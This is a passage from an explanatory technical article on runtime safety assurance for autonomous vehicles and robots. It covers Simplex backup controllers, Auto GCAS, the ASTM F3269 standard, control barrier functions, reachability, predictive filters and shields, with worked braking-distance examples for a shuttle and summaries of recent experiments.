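They tested the simple detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public data. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none of them. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to the detector splitting one vehicle into several parts. They also ran 2,400 simulations in which a vehicle approached a stationary one. In the runs below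 this setup's safe speed of 17.7 m/s, the vehicle with a blinded learned detector did as well as one that braked from the start.

### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex brakes to a stop for any obstacle close enough to be a concern, even one in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this needless braking by letting the learned system and the safety layer exchange information.

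The safety layer uses the learned system's estimate of lane positions to choose its response to an obstacle that the learned system missed. It brakes if the obstacle is in the vehicle's own lane, releases the throttle if it is in an adjacent lane, and ignores it if it is further away. The safety layer also sends the obstacle's position to the learned planner and requests a new plan. The vehicle follows that plan only if the safety layer can verify that it is safe, and otherwise brakes.

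Safety engineers normally keep unverified information out of a safety layer. Bansal and colleagues allow a learned function to supply such information if that function and the obstacle detector do not depend on each other's output. They exclude any function that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault in that function could disable both the detector and the check on it.

They tested the lane information in the CARLA driving simulator, in daylight and clear weather with no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each of three systems made ten runs with the obstacle in its own lane and ten with the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, for 60 runs in all.

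| System | Collisions, own lane | Routes completed, own lane | Collisions, next lane | Routes completed, next lane | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Both safety layers prevented every collision in the vehicle's own lane, but neither vehicle completed the route because each run ended when the vehicle stopped. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the lane information raised route completion from 10% to 70%.

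The learned system in CARLA could not accept instructions to replan, so Bansal and colleagues tested that link in another simulator, nuPlan. The vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs (74%) with an undetected obstacle in its lane, because its planner sometimes began changing lanes before it had to brake. They have not yet tested both links together in one vehicle.

Using lane information also introduces a risk. Suppose that lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, and that each route by which these faults could cause unsafe driving has a probability of 0.5. The paper's formulas then give a probability of unsafe driving of 0.75 for the learned system alone, 0.5 with Perception Simplex and 0.625 with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues accept the higher risk with Synergistic Simplex because neither Simplex design guarantees safety when lane detection is wrong, and such an error can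 cause an accident anyway.

That double failure may be more likely than their term "independent" suggests. They count two functions as independent if neither uses the other's output, but both functions in their test read the same camera and lidar, so low sun could disturb both at once. The vehicle might then place an obstacle from its own lane in the next one and only release the throttle, where Perception Simplex would have braked.

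Synergistic Simplex also inherits the limits on which obstacles the guarantee covers, and it assumes that all sensors work. For the shuttle, the guarantee would cover a pedestrian standing in the road but not one who steps into its path. The safety layer also cannot interpret what an obstacle means. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes by driving between the cones, and a detector that checks only for objects in the way would not have stopped them.

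## How does a simpler backup controller take over?

Perception Simplex applies the Simplex architecture to perception. Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed Simplex in the 1990s, at first to test new controllers safely on working machines. It lets a capable but unverified controller run a machine while a simpler, verified one is ready to take over.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs. Bubble sort is slow but simple enough to prove correct, while a faster program may be too complicated to prove correct. A computer can still use the faster program safely if it stops that program from adding or deleting items, checks that the result is in order, and runs bubble sort whenever the check fails or the result is late. This design is a recovery block whose backup program has been proved correct.

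Commands to a machine are harder to check than sorted lists, because often nobody can say what the correct steering angle is at a given moment. Sha therefore checks the state that the command would lead to. The system accepts a command, even a poor one, if the backup could still recover the machine from that state, and rejects it otherwise.

A Simplex system has a primary controller that normally runs the machine, a backup controller, a runtime monitor that tracks the machine's state, and a switching rule that determines which controller is active. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight control software is much more complex than its secondary software, which uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary software can stabilise.

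The primary controller can be a person. Sha mentions hospital pumps that let patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button. Nobody can verify the patient's behaviour, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

### What the architecture guarantees

The monitor has to check whether the current state is recoverable, meaning that the backup can still reach a safe state without passing through an unsafe one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 mph. The car has broken no rule yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

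*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the set *R* of recoverable states so that the backup, starting anywhere in *R*, keeps the machine in *R* from then on. The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The machine starts in *R*.
2. At each check, the monitor lets the primary controller act only if the machine will still be in *R* at the next check.
3. If it might not be, the backup acts, and by the definition of *R* the machine stays in *R*.

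The machine therefore never leaves *R*, whatever the primary controller does. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can replace or retrain the primary controller without repeating the proof. They still advise having some confidence in that controller, since the architecture is meant to supplement other assurance rather than replace it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends Simplex for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models. The model would propose actions, but the monitor would determine whether it could carry them out. The paper is a research agenda and reports no test of such a system.

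The proof depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail on the shuttle.

The model of the machine and its surroundings has to be correct. If the monitor uses the dry-road braking rate of 4 m/s² when the road is wet, and the backup takes control 18 m from a pedestrian, the shuttle will hit them at about 7 m/s. The model also has to cover how people move. If somebody steps out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead, the shuttle is immediately in an unrecoverable state, so the first step of the argument fails.

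The monitor also needs a sound estimate of the state. It will not switch to the backup controller for a pedestrian whom no sensor has detected, so a Simplex system needs the perception checks described earlier.

The backup has to behave on the actual machine as it was proved to behave. If a brake breaks, the shuttle responds differently, and a backup verified with working brakes may be useless.

Finally, the switch must happen in time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup run correctly in every control cycle. If the operating system crashes and stops both, the machine has no protection. Sha therefore requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt or delay the simple software. One way to prevent this is to build the backup into a hardware circuit, which an operating-system fault cannot reach.

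### Deriving the shuttle's threshold

The shuttle's backup controller simply brakes. If a person is standing in its path at distance *d*, the state is recoverable as long as *d* is at least the stopping distance *S*(*v*), which is 17.5 m at 10 m/s. A monitor that switched at exactly 17.5 m would be too late, because it checks only every 0.1 s. If it measured 17.6 m and did nothing, the shuttle would be 16.6 m from the pedestrian at the next check and could no longer stop. The monitor has to switch while the next state is still recoverable, so it must add the distance covered between checks:

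*d* < *S*(*v*) + *vT*,

where *T* is the time between checks. This gives 17.5 + 1 = 18.5 m. If the sensor can overestimate the distance by up to *e*, the monitor has to add that too. With an error of 1.5 m, it must switch when the measured distance falls below 20 m.

The extra metre assumes that the primary controller cannot drive the shuttle faster than 10 m/s. If it could accelerate the shuttle at 1 m/s² until the next check, the shuttle would reach 10.1 m/s and need 17.8 m to stop. The threshold without sensor error would then rise to 18.8 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* uses a general method, which shrinks the recoverable region by the state's fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time step.

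A fixed margin sometimes causes an unnecessary switch to the backup. Suppose the shuttle is 18.3 m from the pedestrian, with a perfect sensor, and the primary controller is already braking at 3 m/s². The fixed rule would switch because the distance is below the 18.5 m threshold. But after another 0.1 s the shuttle will be 17.3 m away at 9.7 m/s, and from that speed the backup needs only 16.6 m. A monitor that predicts the effect of the actual command can leave the primary controller in charge. The prediction takes more computation and depends more on the model.

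Checking more often also reduces the margin. At 50 checks a second, the distance covered between them falls from 1 m to 0.2 m.

### Handing control back

If the backup returned control as soon as the measured distance rose above the threshold, the controllers could alternate rapidly. For example, three successive checks might measure a pedestrian at 19.8, 20.3 and 19.1 m when the true distances are 20.4, 19.4 and 18.4 m, all within the 1.5 m error. Control would then pass to the backup, back to the primary controller and to the backup again within 0.2 s. On the shuttle, this would mainly jolt passengers and wear the brakes. On other machines it can be dangerous, because alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, as each undoes part of the other's correction.

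Engineers can prevent this with hysteresis, as in the drone's wind limits. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also uses a dwell time, which keeps the backup in control until it has stabilised the machine.

For the shuttle, the developers might return control only once the 25 m ahead has been clear for 3 s. A van parked within that distance would then keep the shuttle stopped indefinitely, so they would need another rule to let it pull away slowly.

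### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two systems with a neural network as the primary controller. In both, the neural network ran under Linux in one part of a computer, while the monitor and backup ran in another. Software called a hypervisor kept the two parts separate, so that a fault or cyberattack on the Linux side could not corrupt the backup.

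The first system balanced a pendulum upright on the end of a rotating arm. Its backup was a simple linear controller. Nesti and colleagues could not calculate the exact region from which this backup would recover, so they fitted an ellipsoid inside it:

*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1,

where *x* lists the two angles and their speeds, and the matrix *P* sets the ellipsoid's shape. The left-hand side works as an index of instability. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and kept control until it fell below 0.1. The monitor ran every 2 ms and also checked whether the network's commands were arriving on time.

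When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which brought the pendulum back near the upright position, and the network then resumed control. The longest of 10,000 measured control cycles took 3.98 ms, only just within the 4 ms deadline.

The guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state, but Nesti and colleagues' monitor checked only the current one because the computer had little time to spare. They argue that the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region, and they never saw a failure caused by skipping the prediction. Skipping it is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but it means their result depends on experiments rather than the proof.

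The second system was a small wheeled rover that drove along a 20 m corridor course. Its monitor used three zones around the rover, based on lidar distances. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the rover to 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s, and one in the inner zone made it stop until a human operator allowed it to continue.

The researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms lidar cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover weaved and came close to the walls, but the zones reduced its speed and it completed the course without a safety stop.

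The researchers set the rover's zones by experiment. They kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only about 2 m wide. They illustrate each of these tests with a single run and give no failure rate. The network and the monitor used the same lidar distances, so neither would have detected an obstacle that the lidar missed.

### Choosing among several backups

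A backup with a small recoverable region has to take over early, which wastes the primary controller's abilities. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) use several backups to enlarge the region. Their delivery robot, which had to stay within 1 m of its path, had two backups that used the same steering method with different settings. The cautious one drove at 1 m/s and could recover from more states, while the fast one drove at up to 1.5 m/s and usually recovered sooner.

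Before the robot moves, a computer calculates the states from which each backup can recover on paths of different curvature. This takes about 100 minutes per backup. During operation, the monitor considers only the curvatures just ahead. It predicts where the primary controller's command will take the robot and lets the command through if at least one backup could recover from there. If none could, the last backup to pass this check takes over. Control can later move from the cautious backup to the fast one but not the other way, so the backups cannot alternate. The primary controller resumes once the robot is close enough to its path.

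Jäger and colleagues first tested this in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof. They reversed the primary controller's steering for 3 s in each of 1,000 runs per set-up, and the monitor looked one control step (0.05 s) ahead. The robot never strayed more than 1 m from the path. With both backups available, the monitor switched to one when the robot was 0.44 m off the path on average, compared with 0.41 m for the cautious backup alone and 0.39 m for the fast one. Having both therefore let the robot drift only 3 to 5 cm further before the primary controller lost control.

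Looking one step ahead failed badly on the real robot. The table gives the largest distance from the path in tests on circles of three curvatures.

| Monitor looks ahead | Cautious backup | Fast backup | Both backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. A longer look-ahead compensated for these omissions by making the monitor switch earlier. With a look-ahead of 0.50 s, the robot still broke the 1 m limit in 3 of 43 interventions when it had both backups, but never when it had only one of them. These violations happened when control passed directly to the fast backup. An extra backup can add failures as well as recoverable states, because it adds switches between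 controllers that can go wrong.

The researchers then had a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot along an urban test track, with the monitor looking 0.6 s ahead. In three runs, the backups intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 s, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. The 0.6 s look-ahead lies between one that sometimes failed and one that never did, so three successful runs are weak evidence that it is reliable. The monitor's calculations took 0.03 ms on average in the circle tests and 4.13 ms at worst, well within the 50 ms control cycle.

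Some good backups are too complex to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that verification with checks during operation. The backup has to supply a sequence of commands that ends in a safe state. If the sequence passes a check, the system stores it and lets the primary controller take one more step. If a later check fails, the system carries out the last stored sequence. In simulation, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding this way, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. The method still needs an accurate model to check each sequence against.

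### Safe commands that ruin the mission

A monitor that checks only for collisions may allow a series of commands that are each safe but together make the trip impossible. For example, if the shuttle has enough charge for 6 km and its depot is 4 km away, a detour that adds 3 km would leave it without power 1 km short of the depot, even if it avoided every collision.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, extend the idea of a recoverable state to such cases. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the vehicle would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission. The mission specifies the checkpoints and destination the vehicle must reach, the areas it must not enter and the limited fuel it can use. When the monitor rejects a command, a fallback controller keeps the vehicle in its lane and slows it down.

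The mission monitor was tested in a highway simulator with faulty planners that skipped checkpoints, entered restricted areas or wasted fuel. Each method was tested in 108 runs. Vehicles completed 44% of missions both with no monitor and with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety. With the mission monitor, they completed 73%, and the share of runs that entered a restricted area fell from 31% to 15%.

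Looking one or two steps ahead raised success to only just over 50%, because the monitor often detected the problem too late to correct it. Looking four steps ahead achieved nearly the full improvement. In runs without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected 1% to 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked.

Tsai and Hariri's fallback controller had already intervened in all 30 runs that still failed, so a better monitor would not have helped much. In 24 of these runs the vehicle also broke a driving-safety limit, which is more serious than missing a checkpoint. There was no proof that the controller could recover, and it often failed to do so in dense traffic.

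A mission monitor can enforce only the rules it has. A monitor that checks only for collisions would let a car enter a closed freeway lane if the lane were empty. A mission monitor could keep the car out, but only if a person or another system had first supplied the information that the lane was closed.

### The F-16 that recovers by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began fitting the system in autumn 2014. The pilot is the primary controller, and the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up.

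Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 *g*, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded just before the aircraft passed through 11,000 feet, and his instructor, flying nearby, ordered him three times to recover. The unconscious pilot could not respond to either. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third order and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

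The system repeatedly simulates the recovery manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position, speed and attitude, and compares the predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes over when that path comes too close to the ground, rather than at a fixed minimum height. Simulating the backup from the current state is another way to test whether that state is recoverable, so engineers don't have to describe all recoverable states in advance.

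A simplified calculation shows why prediction matters. An aircraft dives at angle *γ* and speed *V*, takes *t* seconds to roll level and then pulls up with a net acceleration *a*. It loses a height of

*Vt* sin *γ* + (*V*²/*a*)(1 − cos *γ*).

An aircraft in a 60° dive at 400 knots (206 m/s) loses about 720 m of altitude while recovering, if it takes 1 s to roll and then makes a net pull of 4 *g*. In a 10° dive, it loses only about 50 m. A fixed minimum altitude of 720 m would therefore prevent ordinary low flying, while a minimum of 50 m would be too low to save a pilot in a steep dive.

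Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so a collision-avoidance system that intervened early would interfere with their work, and they might switch it off. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked its three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The system must therefore not create a new danger, and it must stay out of the way while a competent pilot could still recover. For this reason it waits until nearly the last moment at which its own manoeuvre will work, and the pilot can override it.

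Waiting leaves little room for error. In the 60° dive, the aircraft loses nearly 180 m of height with each second of delay, so its position, its predicted performance and the terrain map all have to be accurate. The terrain map doesn't show other aircraft, so preventing mid-air collisions requires a different system.

### What ASTM F3269 asks for

This architecture is of particular interest in aviation because safety targets there are so strict. Hobbs and colleagues put the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure at one in a billion flight hours. It would be impractical to test a learned controller enough to demonstrate that rate.

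ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269 in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it to other aircraft systems in 2021. The standard describes how to use runtime assurance to keep an aircraft within safe bounds when one of its functions is too complex to verify by the usual methods. Its main parts correspond closely to those of Simplex.

| Part in F3269 | Task | Equivalent on the shuttle |
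|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the normal work; may lack full verification | Learned driving software |
| Input manager | Supplies the monitor with data it can trust | Check that rejects lidar data older than 0.1 s |
| Safety monitor | Detects when the system is about to leave its bounds | Comparison of the measured distance with 20 m |
| Switch | Determines which function controls the aircraft | Link to the brakes |
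| Recovery function | Returns the system to safety or keeps it there | Braking at 4 m/s² |

Developers have to verify every part except the complex function to the level the hazard requires. They also have to define the bounds and show that the monitor acts early enough for the recovery function to work. For the shuttle, that evidence would include the derivation of the 20 m threshold, brake tests, and measurements showing that the range error never exceeds 1.5 m. F3269 provides a structure for this argument, but engineers still have to determine the bounds for their own machine.

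## How can unsafe commands be corrected one at a time?

A Simplex system replaces the primary controller when the machine is about to leave its recoverable states, but a smaller correction is often enough. For example, if the shuttle's learned software commands slightly too little braking, a safety filter can increase the braking without changing the steering.

A safety filter changes a command only when necessary to keep the machine in a safe set. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines a safe set as a region from which the machine can stay safe at all future times, so the set corresponds to the recoverable states of a Simplex system.

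It is hard to find a safe set large enough for the robot to do its work. Smaller ones can be easy to find, since a robot that never moves does not collide with anything. An ideal filter would use the largest safe set and change only the commands that would take the robot out of it. The main families of filter differ in how they find a safe set or avoid having to compute one.

### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

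A control barrier function is a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the shuttle approaching a person who stands still, and ignoring the 0.5 s response delay, a suitable choice is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/8,

where *d* is the distance to the person. This is the distance that would be left over if the shuttle braked fully at 4 m/s².

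To keep *h* from becoming negative, it is enough that *h* never decreases when it is zero. A filter that acted only at that point would brake at the last moment. The barrier condition therefore also applies further inside the safe set:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

The margin may shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller. Therefore *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)e<sup>−*αt*</sup>, and a positive margin never reaches zero. With *α* = 1 per second, a margin of 4 m is at least 1.47 m after one second.

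To turn this into a limit on commands, let *u* be the shuttle's acceleration, with negative values for braking. The distance shrinks at the rate *v* and the speed changes at the rate *u*, so

d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − (*v*/4)*u*.

Substituting this into the barrier condition and solving for *u* gives

*u* ≤ 4(*αh*/*v* − 1).

If the shuttle is moving at 8 m/s, *α* is 1 per second and the person is 20 m away, *h* is 12 m and the limit is 2 m/s², so a request to accelerate at 1 m/s² passes unchanged. At a distance of 12 m, *h* is 4 m and the limit is −2 m/s², so the shuttle must brake at 2 m/s² or more. The filter would replace the same request to accelerate with braking at 2 m/s², while a request to brake at 3 m/s² would pass. At a distance of 8 m, *h* is zero and the limit is −4 m/s², which is the maximum braking the shuttle can deliver.

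The constant *α* determines how early the filter acts. With *α* = 1, the shuttle can hold 8 m/s until the person is 16 m away. With *α* = 0.5, it has to start slowing at 24 m. With *α* = 2, it does not have to slow until 12 m, but it then brakes more sharply.

For a machine with several commands, such as steering and braking, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the requested one:

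minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>requested</sub>‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

If the equations of motion and the command limits are both linear in the commands, this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can solve fast enough for real-time control.

Finding a valid *h* is much harder than using one. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, note that no general formula exists. For the shuttle, the obvious candidate *h* = *d* fails because its rate of change, −*v*, doesn't contain the command. A common remedy is to apply the barrier condition twice, first to *d* and then to the resulting quantity. With both constants equal to 1 per second, this gives the limit *u* ≤ *d* − 2*v*. At 10 m/s and 10 m from the person, the method counts the shuttle as safe and requires braking at 10 m/s². But the brakes can manage only 4 m/s², so the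 shuttle needs 12.5 m to stop.

Wang and colleagues found the same flaw with a simulated car on a race track. The doubled condition ignored the car's limited acceleration and steering, so its supposedly safe set included many states from which the car could not stay within its constraints.

### Computing the largest safe set

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the largest safe set directly. Engineers define a function *l* that measures how far a state is from failure, and a computer calculates

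*V*(*x*) = max over all possible commands of the smallest *l* reached from state *x* onwards.

If *V* is negative, even the best response ends in failure. For the shuttle, the best response is full braking, and the closest it then comes to the person is *d* − *v*²/8. The barrier function used above is therefore the shuttle's *V*, which is why it accounts for the limits of the brakes.

The formula for the shuttle's *V* fits on one line because it depends on only two quantities. For most machines, a computer has to calculate *V* on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities. The race car has five (two for position, plus heading, speed and turning rate), and the grid that Wang and colleagues used had about 159 million points. A sixth quantity with 50 levels would have raised that to about 8 billion. They put the practical limit on standard hardware at six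 quantities.

Engineers can go further by splitting a system into parts or training a neural network to approximate *V*. But an approximation can be wrong, and Hsu and colleagues caution that data-driven methods tend to lack well-understood guarantees.

The simplest filter based on *V* leaves every command unchanged until *V* reaches zero and then applies the best evasive command. At 8 m/s, it would let the shuttle continue until the person was 8 m away and then brake at 4 m/s². This interferes as little as possible, but it is rough on standing passengers, and the filter can switch rapidly between the primary controller's command and the evasive one if the primary controller keeps driving towards the boundary.

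Abrupt overrides also hinder a controller that continues to learn in operation. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, explain that many different unsafe requests then lead to the same executed command, so the controller gets little information about which request was worse. Their method, AutoSafe, blends the two commands:

*u* = (1 − *λ*)*u*<sub>requested</sub> + *λu*<sub>safe</sub>,

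where *λ* rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. If the shuttle's controller requests acceleration at 1 m/s² and the safe command is to brake at 4 m/s², then *λ* = 0.6 gives braking at 2 m/s². They tested AutoSafe in simulation and on a physical cart that balances a pole. The rule they derive for *λ* tolerates a small chosen probability of an unsafe command, so it offers a weaker assurance than a hard limit.

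### Looking for a safe continuation

At each control cycle, a predictive safety filter searches for a plan, without needing a map of the safe set. The plan must start with a command close to the requested one, break no constraint, and end in a state where the machine can stay safe indefinitely, which for the shuttle could be standing still. If the search succeeds, the filter sends the first command of the plan and, like Black-Box Simplex, keeps the rest in reserve in case a later search fails.

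Suppose the shuttle is again travelling at 8 m/s, 12 m from the person, and its controller requests acceleration at 1 m/s² for the next 0.1 s. The shuttle would then be 11.2 m away and travelling at 8.1 m/s, and full braking would stop it in 8.2 m. Because it could still stop in time, the predictive filter allows the command, which the barrier filter replaced with braking. The predictive filter therefore intervenes later than the barrier filter and brakes harder when it does.

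The search takes much more computation than one barrier condition. A 3 s plan in steps of 0.1 s, with a steering and a braking command at each step, has 60 unknowns, and the computer has to find them ten times a second. *A Scalable Safety Critical Control Framework for Nonlinear Systems* describes a tradeoff in which safe sets computed in advance scale poorly to complex machines, while planning during operation takes a lot of computation.

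A filter that keeps a machine safe may still let it weave or drift, because safety does not guarantee stability. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds conditions that also make the machine settle towards a target, and demonstrates them on a driver-assistance system that has to follow a reference path.

### Shields for discrete choices

When a controller chooses from a short list of actions, such as "wait" or "enter the junction", engineers can write its safety requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold or in what order events may occur. A computer then calculates a shield, which blocks any action that could make a later violation unavoidable. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error.

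Suppose a warehouse robot moves one cell at a time, uses one unit of charge per step even when it waits, and must never run out of charge away from its charger. The computer first marks the forbidden states, where the robot has no charge and is at least one cell from the charger. It then works in rounds, marking every state from which all available actions lead to marked states, until a round adds nothing. The first round adds all states with one unit of charge and two or more cells to go, and the second adds those with two units and three or more cells to go. If the robot is three cells from the charger with four units of charge, the shield blocks a move further away, because the robot would then be four cells away with three units, which is a marked state.

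Temporal logic can also express rules that depend on past events. The Waymo car that moved off when traffic hid a police officer would have needed a rule such as "after a stop signal, do not enter the junction until the officer gives the signal to go." In symbols this is

**G**(stop → (¬enter **W** go)),

where **G** means "always" and *a* **W** *b* means that *a* holds unless and until *b* happens. A shield for this rule has to store whether a stop order is in force, and it still depends on the car recognising both signals.

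| Family | What engineers have to supply | What the guarantee covers | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Model of the machine; a valid *h* | The machine stays where *h* ≥ 0 | Small optimisation in each cycle |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Model; definition of failure | The largest safe set, as accurately as the grid allows | Very heavy in advance; lookup in operation |
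| Predictive filter | Model; a final state that is safe indefinitely | A safe continuation exists after every command | Optimisation of a whole plan in each cycle |
| Shield | Finite model of states and actions; logical rules | No permitted action makes a violation unavoidable | Grows with the number of states in advance; lookup in operation |

### Three filters built on a backup manoeuvre

Engineers can base a safety filter on a reliable backup manoeuvre, such as pulling over. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, April 2026) compares three such filters: Backup CBF (control barrier function), Model Predictive Shielding and gatekeeper.

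The last two simulate a candidate trajectory in which the primary controller drives for *T*<sub>S</sub> and the backup controller then takes over for *T*<sub>B</sub>. The candidate is valid if the machine satisfies every constraint throughout and ends in a region where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely.

Model Predictive Shielding tests a single switching time, the next check, which might be 0.1 s away. If that time is valid, the primary controller stays in charge. Otherwise the backup takes over. Gatekeeper tests many switching times up to a chosen horizon and uses the latest valid one. The primary controller stays in charge as long as any switching time above zero is valid.

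Backup CBF simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and uses the smallest margin along that path as its *h*. It then changes the requested command as little as possible to satisfy barrier conditions along the whole path, instead of switching controllers.

Kim, Menon and colleagues compared the filters by the set of states in which each leaves the primary controller's command unchanged. Gatekeeper's set contains that of Model Predictive Shielding, because the switching times that gatekeeper tests include the only one that Model Predictive Shielding tests. Gatekeeper's set also contains that of Backup CBF, except possibly for states on its edge.

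The difference matters when the primary controller is driving safely but the backup manoeuvre is about to become impossible. Suppose the road ahead is clear and the shuttle's backup is to pull into a lay-by, but a cyclist is catching up on that side. In 0.1 s the cyclist will be too close for the shuttle to pull across, so Model Predictive Shielding makes it pull in now, even though it could safely drive on. This false intervention happens because the filter assesses safety by the backup manoeuvre, a problem that Kim, Menon and colleagues call "safety evaluation on backup". Gatekeeper also tests switching to the backup after 3 s, when the cyclist will have passed, so it lets the shuttle continue.

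In a similar simulated case, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to reach a goal in a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at 3 m/s. The robot's backup was to hide in a side pocket. With gatekeeper, it hid once, left when it could still return to safety later, and reached the goal. With the other two filters, it kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal.

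| Filter | Time the primary controller was left alone, hallway | Goal reached, hallway | Time left alone, highway | Average computing time, hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | 10.3 ms |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | 1.3 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 10.9 ms (1.3 ms when run in parallel) |

These are averages of only five trials per scenario, and one of the authors, Dimitra Panagou, also helped develop gatekeeper. Gatekeeper's advantage also comes with a risk, because the shuttle may have no usable backup during the 3 s in which it drives past the lay-by. Its safety then depends on the cyclist and everyone else moving as predicted. In the hallway, gatekeeper's predictions extended up to 22 s ahead, which is reasonable for an obstacle moving at constant speed but not for a child on a pavement.

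### A library of fallbacks

Searching over switching times doesn't help if the backup manoeuvre is itself unsuitable, such as hard braking on ice. In May 2026 Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, proposed a filter that chooses from a library of manoeuvres, such as stopping and swerving to either side. In each control cycle, it works as follows:

1. It simulates every manoeuvre for a few seconds from the current state, in parallel.
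2. It discards those that break a constraint or leave no permitted command.
3. Of the rest, it selects the manoeuvre whose barrier condition leaves the widest range of commands open.
4. It sends the command within that range that is closest to the requested one.

Suppose the shuttle's acceleration can range from −4 to 1 m/s². If a condition based on braking permits −4 to −2 and one based on swerving into an empty bay permits −4 to 0.5, the filter uses the second. The shuttle doesn't have to swerve, because the filter uses the manoeuvre only to set the limit on acceleration commands. The library also includes the primary controller's course, so the filter can detect when driving on is safe.

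Kim, Okamoto and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials of each task. The table gives the share that failed because of a collision, because the filter found no permitted command or, for the hospital robot, because time ran out. The ranges cover the results for three backup manoeuvres.

| Task | Model Predictive Shielding | gatekeeper | Backup CBF | Policy Library CBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital robot meeting stretchers in a corridor | 96% | 86% | 100% | 14% |
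| Car meeting obstacles on black ice | 73–80% | 76–82% | 34–62% | 0% |
| Drone in a warehouse, simplified flight model | 77% | 68% | 74% | 0% |
| Drone among 48 moving obstacles, fuller flight model | 100% | 100% | 15% | 0% |

The experiments were designed to challenge the older filters. Their backups were valid at the start, but later changes in friction or new obstacles could make them useless. The results show that a single fixed backup is fragile when conditions change, but they don't show how the filters compare when the backup stays valid. Zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

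Intervening as little as possible at each moment can be a poor rule over a longer period. A variant of the new filter that chose the manoeuvre requiring the smallest immediate correction completed only 1% of the hospital trials. It usually kept the robot moving along the corridor until the stretchers left no time or room to escape. The full version made the robot wait in a side room instead.

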